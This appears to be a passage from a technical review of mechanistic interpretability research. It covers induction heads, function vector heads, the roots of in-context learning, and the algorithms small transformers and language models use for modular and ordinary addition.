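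Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. This is a lenient test because both counts include tokens per update as a factor, and that ranged from about 500 to 2 million, so even a formula with the wrong exponents could produce a high correlation. The experiments that varied one setting at a time provide better support. Each increase in batch or context size reduced the number of updates needed, and three random seeds gave similar results. Model size had no significant effect, so the formula leaves it out. This has not been tested on models much larger than 7 billion parameters.

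The formula assumes that the heads form at all, which depends on repetition in the text. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, they never did. Aoyama and colleagues distinguish two properties of repetition:

- Frequency is the share of tokens at which an earlier token comes up again, as when the second "a" appears in "a b … a".
- Reliability is the probability that the next token is then "b", as it was before.

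They trained 60 models on artificial text with different values of each. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, induction heads formed. With the values reversed, they did not, although "a b … a b" is equally common in both cases, at 9% of tokens. In the second case, copying would be wrong nine times out of ten, so a head that always copied would presumably do more harm than good. The boundary between success and failure was roughly

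reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

At a frequency of 0.1, this gives a reliability of about 0.37. In the experiments, heads formed at a reliability of 0.3 but not at 0.2. Other properties of the text also mattered near this boundary. For example, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only in text that, like natural language, had a few very common tokens, many rare ones, and groups of tokens that behaved alike.

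### Which training text matters

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the training passages that help induction heads form in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They used influence functions, which rely on gradients, to estimate how much a score for a chosen head's behaviour would change if one training example counted for more.

They tested the estimates by retraining. Leaving out the most influential passages, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the heads, while repeating those passages sped up their formation. Removing or repeating random passages had little effect. Many of the influential passages were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code, and one was the string "Aczg" over and over. This fits Aoyama and colleagues' finding that reliable repetition matters.

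The two studies differ slightly on timing. Aoyama and colleagues found that more repetition made the score rise more steeply, but found no significant change in when the rise began. Their comparison used only a few training runs, and the estimated start was earlier with more repetition.

No small set of passages seems to be essential for the heads to form. Influential examples appeared evenly throughout training, and the heads' scores still rose when Chen and colleagues ignored 95% of the examples during the period when the heads normally form. The influential passages mainly affect how fast the heads form, and models trained with and without them ended up with similar scores.

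Chen and colleagues then had a language model extract patterns from the influential passages and write programs to generate similar text. Adding text based on the 14-million-parameter model's passages raised the 160-million-parameter model's induction score from 0.508 to 0.558 at the end of the test period. Text based on the larger model's own passages raised it only to 0.521. The same kind of repetition evidently helps both models, though they span a narrow range of sizes.

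### Transplanting the circuit

If the two-head account is right, putting the circuit into an untrained model should give it whatever advantage the circuit provides. Fittschen and colleagues tested this with models of 127 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads. They trained a "donor" on 100 million words of English, replaced its tokenizer, token vectors and output matrix so that nothing tied to its old vocabulary remained, and trained it again on different English text. The retrained donor learned faster than a model that started from random weights.

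The donor's lead was greatest while only the donor had induction heads, and it shrank as the other model formed its own, after about 15 to 30 million words. The donor's induction heads were also in nearly the same places whatever the random seed. In models without a donor, the heads were in different places each time, even when the layers started from identical random weights.

Fittschen and colleagues then copied parts of the donor into a randomly initialised model. In a reverse experiment, they gave the same parts of the donor new random weights. The table shows the percentage of the donor's lead that each model had after another 30 million words. The random heads came from the same layers as the circuit's heads.

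| Parts | Copied into a random model | Randomised in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14 | 30 |
| First layer and 2 previous-token heads | 64 | 28 |
| First layer, 2 previous-token heads and 4 induction heads | 79 | 6 |
| First layer and 6 random heads | 37 | 28 |
| 2 previous-token heads and 4 induction heads | 15 | 59 |
| 6 random heads | −12 | 97 |

Adding the circuit's heads to the first layer improves performance by 65 points, compared with 23 for random heads. But the circuit's heads achieve little without the first layer, so the usual account of two kinds of head is incomplete. A previous-token head has to attend by position, whatever the tokens are. These models encode position by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. If the query and key vectors are the same at every position before rotation, their dot product afterward depends only on the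 distance between positions.

In the donor, the first layer's feed-forward part supplies the constant vector this requires. Setting its output to zero lowered one previous-token head's score from 0.99 to 0.03. Replacing the output with its average, which keeps only the constant, gave a score of 1.00. Models that encode position differently may not need this component.

Copied weights could still contain some knowledge of English, so Fittschen and colleagues also built the circuit by hand. They used measurements of the donor but none of its weights, and they put the heads in the same places. Before any training, the induction heads had prefix-matching scores of 0.74–0.81. The researchers then compared the models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would be as hard to predict. After 30 million words, the median perplexity was 88.4 for the random model,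 70.9 for the donor and 70.5 for the model with the hand-built circuit. The hand-built model's improvement over the random model was 102% of the donor's, though the difference from 100% is within the variation between seeds.

This is unusually strong evidence for an account of a mechanism, because if the account had left out an essential step, the circuit would probably not have worked. The evidence supports the full account, including the constant vector, but only for one small architecture and exact repeats of short patterns. Fittschen and colleagues measured only perplexity, so their experiment doesn't show whether these heads drive few-shot learning.

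The head start from an induction circuit also fades, because a random model soon forms its own. After 10 million words of the second training stage, the best English donor had a perplexity 45% lower than the random model's. After 300 million words, the donor used for the transplants led by only 0.8%, which is within the noise. By then, a donor trained on artificial sequences of brackets was 3% better than the random model, although it had formed no induction heads in its first stage of training.

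Other kinds of early training can have more lasting benefits. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, first trained models on grids of cells that change according to hidden rules. These models had 22 times as many heads with above-chance prefix-matching scores as untrained models did. After further training on 98 billion tokens of text, a 3-billion-parameter model still had about 6% lower perplexity than one trained only on text. The text-only model would have formed induction heads long before that point, so having them early probably doesn't explain the lasting gain.

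## Do induction heads drive in-context learning in large models?

In-context learning means getting better at a task from material in the prompt, with no change to the weights. In 2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* proposed that induction heads account for most of it in transformers of any size. Later experiments support part of this. Induction heads also exist in models far larger than those in which researchers discovered them, and these models need them to copy from the prompt. But in models above about a billion parameters, few-shot learning, where a model picks up a task from a few examples, seems to depend mostly on a different kind of head.

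### The original case

The 2022 hypothesis covers more than literal repetition. According to it, large models have heads that match the current token to a similar earlier one and predict something similar to what followed it. This "fuzzy" induction might explain, for instance, how a model continues a list of translations.

The evidence came from 34 transformers, which the researchers examined throughout training, and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Early in training, every model with more than one layer went through a short period in which induction heads formed and most of the improvement in in-context learning took place. The modified architecture described earlier, which made induction heads easier to form, shifted the improvement too. In small models, ablating the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the case rests on timing, on examples of heads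 that copy random tokens and also follow more abstract patterns, and on how smoothly the measurements change from small models to large ones. The paper rates its own evidence like this:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward parts | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
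| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

Timing alone is weak evidence, because any other mechanism that forms in the same short period would also coincide with the improvement. The paper warns that the correlations in large models could be confounded.

Even in small models, a head that matters for copying is only part of the mechanism. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that each of eight small open models had a head with a prefix-matching score of at least 0.869, where chance is about 0.011. Ablating the top head made the models worse at copying, but ablating the feed-forward part of the same layer did about as much damage or more. Models with a higher top score tended to gain more from context, but the correlation of 0.57 was not significant with only eight models.

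### Two measures of in-context learning

Much of the later disagreement comes from what people measure. The 2022 paper used the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Loss usually falls as the context gets longer. The size of the fall is

token-loss difference = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500

Suppose the average loss is 2.6 at token 50 and 2.2 at token 500. The difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as high a probability at the later position. The paper subtracts in the opposite order, so it would report this difference as −0.4.

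Other researchers measure few-shot accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right after seeing some solved examples. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer is "Cairo". Copying can't produce that answer, because the word isn't in the prompt. But a model that can copy will predict token 500 of a long document much better than token 50, because long documents repeat names and phrases. The 2022 paper uses this difference in loss because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks, but acknowledges that the measure doesn't isolate any particular ability.

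### Function vector heads

The main rival explanation of few-shot learning involves function vectors. Todd and colleagues found that the outputs of a few attention heads carry a compact representation of the task the examples demonstrate. Adding the function vector for antonyms to a model's activations can make it produce antonyms even when the prompt contains no examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. They found induction heads by their prefix-matching scores. To find function vector heads, they scored each head as follows:

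1. Run the model on prompts with ten correct examples of a task, and average the head's output over these prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace the head's output with the average from step 1.

score = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

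Suppose the shuffled prompt ends in "clean:" and the model gives "dirty" a probability of 5%. If replacing one head's output with the average raises this to 12%, the head scores 0.07. The average comes from many antonym prompts with different answers, so it has to carry something those prompts have in common, not simply the word "dirty".

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score hardly overlapped. Seven models had no head in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were related. In most models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function vector score.

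This correlation complicates ablation, because removing the best induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran each ablation twice. The first time, they removed the highest-scoring heads. The second time, they removed the best induction heads but kept any in the top 2% for function vectors, and did the reverse for function vector heads. To remove a head, they replaced its output with an average. They tested the models on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads.

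In the simple ablations, removing function vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, and removing induction heads lowered it more than removing random ones. With the overlapping heads left intact, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still lowered it a lot. The gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model they mattered about equally.

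The token-loss difference gave the opposite result. In models above 345 million parameters, it depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads, though the gap shrank in larger models. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads. So the 2022 paper may have been right about the token-loss difference, even if that difference is a poor guide to few-shot learning.

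The ablations may understate the role of induction heads. Function vector heads were selected by their effect on few-shot answers, and induction heads by where they attend on random tokens, so the comparison favours function vector heads. Other heads may also have compensated for the missing induction heads, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2.

A group of heads can also look unimportant because its members work against each other. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave Pythia models four examples of a hidden rule about pairs of numbers and had them label a fifth pair "A" or "B". Among the heads that responded to the examples' labels, some supported the right answer and others suppressed it. In the 410-million-parameter model, removing the supporting heads on one task lowered the log odds of the right answer by 0.25, removing the suppressing heads raised them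 by 0.29, and removing both groups changed almost nothing. Removing the suppressing heads also raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and task, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But where the two groups nearly cancelled out, accuracy was only 54.6% before the suppressing heads were removed and 61.4% after, so the model had barely learned the task.

### Do induction heads turn into function vector heads?

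Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise around when the induction heads appeared and kept rising for the rest of training. Many of the heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed from a function vector head to an induction head.

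One explanation is that induction is a stepping stone to a better mechanism, which replaces it during training. This doesn't account for the function vector heads that never had high induction scores. Another is that some heads act as both induction and function vector heads, and their induction scores fall only because their attention spreads over more things. In that case, function vector heads without any induction behaviour should matter less, but removing them did serious damage. Yin and Steinhardt therefore lean towards the first explanation, and suggest testing it by suppressing induction heads during training.

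### Tasks that do need induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, had reached a very different conclusion with Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In their letter tasks, the model sees sequences labelled "Foo" if they follow a pattern, such as X H X H, and "Bar" if the letters are random. In a word task, the label depends on the categories of two words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and, as a control, random heads from the same layers. They also ran a separate test in which they kept the heads but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy in per cent with ten examples in the prompt and 3% of heads affected, where chance is 50%.

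| Task | Full model | Induction heads removed | Only their induction attention blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 50.7 | 52.3 | 71.5 |
| Word categories | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |

Removing 1% of the heads, about ten out of 1,024, lowered accuracy on the repetition task to 59.7%. On ordinary language tasks, removing induction heads took away most of the benefit of examples in the prompt.

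Both papers measured few-shot accuracy, so the choice of measure can't explain their disagreement. Yin and Steinhardt attribute it to the overlap between induction heads and function vector heads. Their simple ablations also made induction heads look important, and Crosbie and Shutova did not control for function vector scores. The tasks probably matter too, because every answer in the table is either "Foo" or "Bar" and both words are in the prompt. A head can therefore produce the right answer by finding a similar example and copying its label.

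Blocking only the induction attention may not avoid the problem of overlap, even though it leaves the rest of each head's computation intact. In these prompts, each label follows a colon and the question ends with a colon, so blocking attention to whatever followed similar tokens probably also hides the labels, which function vector heads may need as well. In Wang's experiments, the heads that supported the right answer put 34–52% of their attention on the examples' labels.

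The evidence is clearer for tasks that consist entirely of repetition. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan et al., 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models on sequences built from chunks such as "b c a" and "c b a", repeated in random order. Here "c" is followed by "a" in the first chunk and by "b" in the second, so attending equally to everything that has followed "c" isn't enough to predict what comes next. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter models to guessing and severely impaired the 3 billion parameter model. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

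Some of these induction heads are more selective than the basic circuit. Heads in early layers attended to any token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, while some heads in later layers used the rest of the prompt to favour the right successor. For example, one text mentions San Antonio, San Francisco and the Alamo, then says how much the writer liked "San". One selective head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco". Another selective head still attended to successors after a previous-token head in the preceding layer was ablated, but mostly to the wrong ones. The previous-token head therefore seems to pass on more than the identity of the previous token.

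### Changing how much copying pays in training

Removing heads from a finished model can't show what the model would have learned without them. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) changes the training instead. Its method, HAPAX, ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair already seen in the same context. In "a b c a b", it ignores the loss on the second "b", because "a b" has occurred before. The model still reads this token but isn't trained to predict it. The researchers trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. They trained one normally and the other with HAPAX, which ignored the loss on 31.7% of the tokens.

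At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at copying random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Having fewer tokens to learn from doesn't explain the gap. After 5,000 steps, a model trained to ignore the same number of tokens, chosen at random, copied with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX.

Şahin and colleagues then tested few-shot learning on 34 tasks whose answers the model has to produce itself, such as naming a country's capital. When a task has only a few possible answers, the right one may still appear among the five examples, so they also ran a version in which no example had the same answer as the question. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

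| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out of examples | HAPAX, answer kept out of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

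The HAPAX model lost much of its copying ability but almost none of its average few-shot accuracy. Its lead over the ordinary model when the answer is missing from the examples is partly an artefact of the test, which penalises any model that copies labels. In one task, the model has to name which of four instruments a musician plays. The ordinary model got 23.9% right in the standard test, about what guessing would give, and 0.0% when the right label was missing. The word-form and translation tasks are better evidence, because keeping the answer out of the examples hardly changed the scores, and HAPAX did better in both versions.

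The experiment also shows that a sudden burst of strong induction heads is not a necessary stepping stone to function vectors. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads had prefix-matching scores above 0.8 at some point, while the HAPAX model had only one such head. Function vector heads formed in the HAPAX model anyway, and few-shot learning depended on them. Weaker induction might still be necessary, since HAPAX did not eliminate it.

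A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored pairs made of similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a leading space. Copying fell by 89%, but average few-shot accuracy also fell, to 10.9%, although translation improved to 7.9%. Few-shot learning may need the fuzzier kind of copying, or the model may have had too little left to learn from, because the rule ignored more than half of all tokens. The control with randomly ignored tokens matched only the milder rule, so it can't show which explanation is right.

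HAPAX also helps explain what the token-loss difference measures. In the ordinary model, this measure improved suddenly when copying emerged. In the HAPAX model, it got worse during training, although few-shot learning developed at about the same time as in the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues computed the measure only at positions where copying couldn't give the right token, the ordinary model no longer showed the sudden improvement, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The sudden improvement that led people to connect induction heads with in-context learning in general was therefore mostly an improvement in copying.

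An approach tried before HAPAX penalised the attention pattern of induction heads directly. This lowered the prefix-matching scores, but the model could still copy, because it learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position. A low prefix-matching score therefore doesn't prove that a model can't copy.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite and gave models extra practice at copying. Their method, Bi-Induct, mixes snippets into the training text, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20. Other versions repeat the tokens in reverse order or mix both directions. The snippets are frequent at first and gradually disappear. All models of the same size get the same amount of computation.

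In models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, the snippets produced strong induction heads two or three layers earlier in the network. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had higher early peaks. Few-shot scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed at any size (24.3 against 24.2 for the best version at a billion parameters). On 19 simpler tasks, most of which involve transforming or selecting words, the largest natural-text model did clearly better than those trained with snippets.

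Sabry and Belz then ablated either the top 2% of induction heads in each layer or the same number of random heads. The table shows the percentage change in the average score on the simpler tasks.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With copying snippets: induction heads removed | With copying snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
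| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

The models trained without the snippets depended most on their induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that training on the snippets produces several heads that can substitute for one another. The figures are noisy, since removing random heads raised one score by 17%, and the ablations did not exclude heads that also carry function vectors. The snippets also replaced some natural text, which may explain part of the difference in performance. Still, training that strengthened the usual signs of induction did not improve the models' few-shot learning.

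### Copying words instead of tokens

The prefix-matching test finds heads that copy one token at a time. Translating "pommes de terre" as "potatoes" requires something else, because the two expressions have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For example, "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". They patched each head's output from a prompt containing the word into one without it, just before the word would begin again. A head that raised the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead, was presumably carrying the whole word, and they call such heads concept induction heads. For comparison, they also ranked heads by how much each raised the probability of the next token in a random sequence.

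The two rankings had little overlap. When about to copy a word, token-level heads attended to its first token, while concept-level heads attended to its last token, where models tend to store the word's meaning. After ablation of the token-level heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and give synonyms and antonyms. Ablating the concept-level heads impaired those three abilities but not its copying of nonsense. The model could still copy English words after either ablation. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

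With 32 token-level heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. Llama-3-8B, asked to copy a loop in Python, wrote a shorter program that did the same thing.

This makes Yin and Steinhardt's conclusion more convincing in one respect, because Feucht and colleagues chose the token-level heads by their effect on the output rather than their attention, and removing them still left tasks like translation intact. But it also limits the conclusion, because the 2022 hypothesis included fuzzy induction, and concept-level heads do something similar. The ablations count against the narrower idea that heads which copy literal tokens drive few-shot learning.

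Concept-level heads seem to carry a word's meaning and function vector heads the task to perform on it, though the top-scoring head is the same for both in each of the two Llama models. Patching concept-level heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one made Llama-2-7B output the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Patching function vector heads between translation prompts changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

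Function vectors also carry information about the prompt's format, not only the task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, vectors for the same task were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B had to respond to "salty" after a mixture of antonyms and French translations. The antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

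Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same task, whatever the format. In every model, at most four of the top 20 such heads were also among the top 20 for function vectors. Vectors built from these heads had smaller effects than function vectors, but the effects were more consistent across formats. The work shows that function vectors influence few-shot answers in models ten times as large as Yin and Steinhardt's, but it doesn't compare function vectors with induction heads.

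### Models that reuse their layers

How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on its architecture. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three models of about 3 billion parameters trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers. The second started with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly copying a block of its layers, and the copies then trained separately. The third was a looped model, which runs the text through one block of eight layers twice.

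In all three models, removing function vector heads lowered few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads harmed the token-loss difference more. These results, obtained with the same precaution about overlapping heads, confirm Yin and Steinhardt's main findings. But when Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, both measures fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. With 9% of heads removed, the harm from losing induction heads increased with context length, and in the grown and looped models it eventually exceeded the harm from losing function vector heads.

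The grown model seems to have additional induction heads because copying layers also copies their heads. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descended from two that already had high scores when the model had four layers. These models also gained more from context. With eight worked examples, the grown model solved about 7 percentage points more grade-school maths problems than the ordinary one. Kapl and colleagues did not test whether the additional induction heads caused that gain.

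## Which other mechanisms from small models reappear in large ones?

Induction heads are the best-studied mechanism that small and large transformers share. Researchers have also worked out how small transformers add numbers and how they fit a rule to examples in the prompt. Language models add numbers in a recognisably similar way, but there is much weaker evidence that they learn from examples as small transformers do.

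### Adding numbers on a circle

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. 60 + 70 makes 130, which is one full turn and 17 more, so the answer is 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all such sums. It eventually answered almost all the others correctly, using this algorithm:

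1. The token vectors place each number t on several circles. On circle k, the coordinates of t are cos(wt) and sin(wt), with w = 2πk/113.
2. The attention and feed-forward parts combine the coordinates of the two numbers a and b. They use the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 if c is correct.
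4. The logit of c is a weighted sum of these values over all circles.

The model relied on five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 60 + 70, they give these values for the right answer and two wrong ones, if all circles count equally:

| Circle | Answer 17 | Answer 18 | Answer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| k = 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| k = 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
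| k = 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| k = 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The numbers 17 and 25 are almost at the same point on circle 14, because the eight steps between them make 112/113 of a turn. That circle alone barely separates them, but only the right answer gets the maximum on every circle.

The ablations support this account unusually well. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula left out nothing that improved the model's predictions. The output weights map the feed-forward neurons to logits almost entirely along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each circle. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability.

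### The same circles, another algorithm

A small change to the network can produce a different algorithm for the same task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). Their example network with ordinary attention added angles, as on a clock. Another, with attention fixed to weight every position equally, also placed numbers on circles but averaged the two numbers' points instead of adding their angles.

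An ordinary clock face shows why averaging works. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. The midpoint between 6 and 10 lies on the opposite side, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. A network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. Around each line is a pair of opposite slices, hence the name "pizza". On a single circle, the two algorithms give different logits:

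clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is zero for numbers opposite each other. On a clock face, for instance, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The pizza network should therefore fail on such pairs if it has only one circle, and it did. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. With only one circle left, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's logits, and the clock formula about 75%.

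Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the learned attention the network kept. Networks tended to use the pizza algorithm below a certain level of attention and the clock algorithm above it. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched to the clock. More attention probably leads to the clock because that algorithm has to multiply two inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which a feed-forward layer can easily compute.

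Many networks that solved the task perfectly probably used neither algorithm. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had token vectors arranged in a circle, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers. In others, the vectors lay along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these cases for later study. Many of the networks had weakened attention, so the percentages don't describe ordinary transformers.

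Whether two networks share a mechanism also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several different numbers. On this view, both kinds of network combine partial information about the answer from each circle, and they differ only in how they compute each part.

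A shared mechanism can also be hard to recognise. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on modular multiplication treat each number as a power of a fixed number and add the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A Fourier analysis that orders the numbers by exponent finds only a few frequencies. Multiplication had seemed to need a less interpretable algorithm than addition because an analysis in the usual order found that networks used all frequencies. A search for circles in that order would also have missed the ones that appear when the numbers are ordered by exponent.

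### Addition in language models

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as generalised helices, which combine a straight line with circles. The linear part grows steadily with the number, and the circular parts repeat at regular intervals, as the last digit does every ten numbers. The models then add with the clock algorithm, although they learned from general text.

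Adding along the straight line alone would be simpler, but the paper conjectures that the circles make the result more accurate, just as writing a number in digits is more precise than marking its position on a slide rule. In preliminary tests on GPT-J, one of the models, the straight line was so noisy that using it alone would have been considerably less accurate.

Other researchers describe arithmetic in language models differently. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues attributed it to many narrow heuristics. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues described two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. The two-path account is partly compatible with the helix account, because a last digit is a position on a circle with ten steps, and the approximate size could come from the straight part of a helix. Narrow heuristics are harder to reconcile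 with a single formula, though many small rules might together approximate one. In the modular addition network, 433 of the 512 neurons each closely followed a single frequency, so a neuron can look specialised and still be part of a general algorithm.

The best-supported similarity between small and large models is therefore that both represent numbers partly with periodic features. There is less agreement about how models turn these features into an answer. A model that adds numbers using their positions on circles doesn't need a separate variable for the carried 1, which might explain why the methods in the MIB benchmark had so little success locating one.

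### Learning from examples by gradient descent

A prompt can also contain examples of a numerical rule. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) used linear regression to study how transformers learn from such prompts. In most of its experiments, a prompt contained ten examples, each a list of ten numbers x and an answer y = Wx, followed by a new x. The weights W changed with every prompt, so the model had to infer them from the examples.

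An ordinary program could start from a guess for W and improve it by gradient descent on the squared error. With N examples and a learning rate η, one step changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

If the first guess is W = 0, the prediction for a new input x after one step is

ŷ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention head can compute this sum directly if it omits the softmax, so that its attention weights are plain dot products. The new input x serves as the query, the xᵢ as the keys and the yᵢ as the values. Suppose the rule is y = 3x, the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), the new input is 4, and η is 0.2. The head outputs 0.1 × (3 × 4 + 6 × 8) = 6. One step of gradient descent raises W from 0 to 1.5, which gives the same prediction, 1.5 × 4 = 6. The right answer is 12, and a second step would bring the prediction to 9.

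The constructed weights show that a transformer could implement gradient descent. To test whether training finds this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer without a softmax and compared it with one step of gradient descent at the best learning rate. The two had the same average error, even on inputs larger than those in training. After a simple rescaling, averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones didn't change the error. The layer also behaved like gradient descent when applied repeatedly, although it had been trained to be applied only once. The last two tests are the most convincing because they check more than whether the predictions match on familiar data.

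The match is looser in models with more layers. These models did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour fitted a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, but for five layers the variant needed ten tuned parameters, and averaging the trained and constructed weights now increased the error. Models with a softmax and the other parts of a standard transformer still resembled gradient descent, but less closely.

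The construction also assumes that each token contains both an input and its answer. When von Oswald and colleagues put them in separate tokens, a two-layer model first learned to copy neighbouring tokens together, much as a previous-token head does for an induction head. Its error then fell to that of one gradient step rather than two. The first layer needed a softmax to do this copying.

### The test on LLaMA-7B

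Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that von Oswald and colleagues trained their models directly to learn from examples. A language model is trained to predict text, and its ability to learn from examples emerges during that training. Evidence that a transformer can learn gradient descent from regression problems therefore doesn't show that a language model learns it from text.

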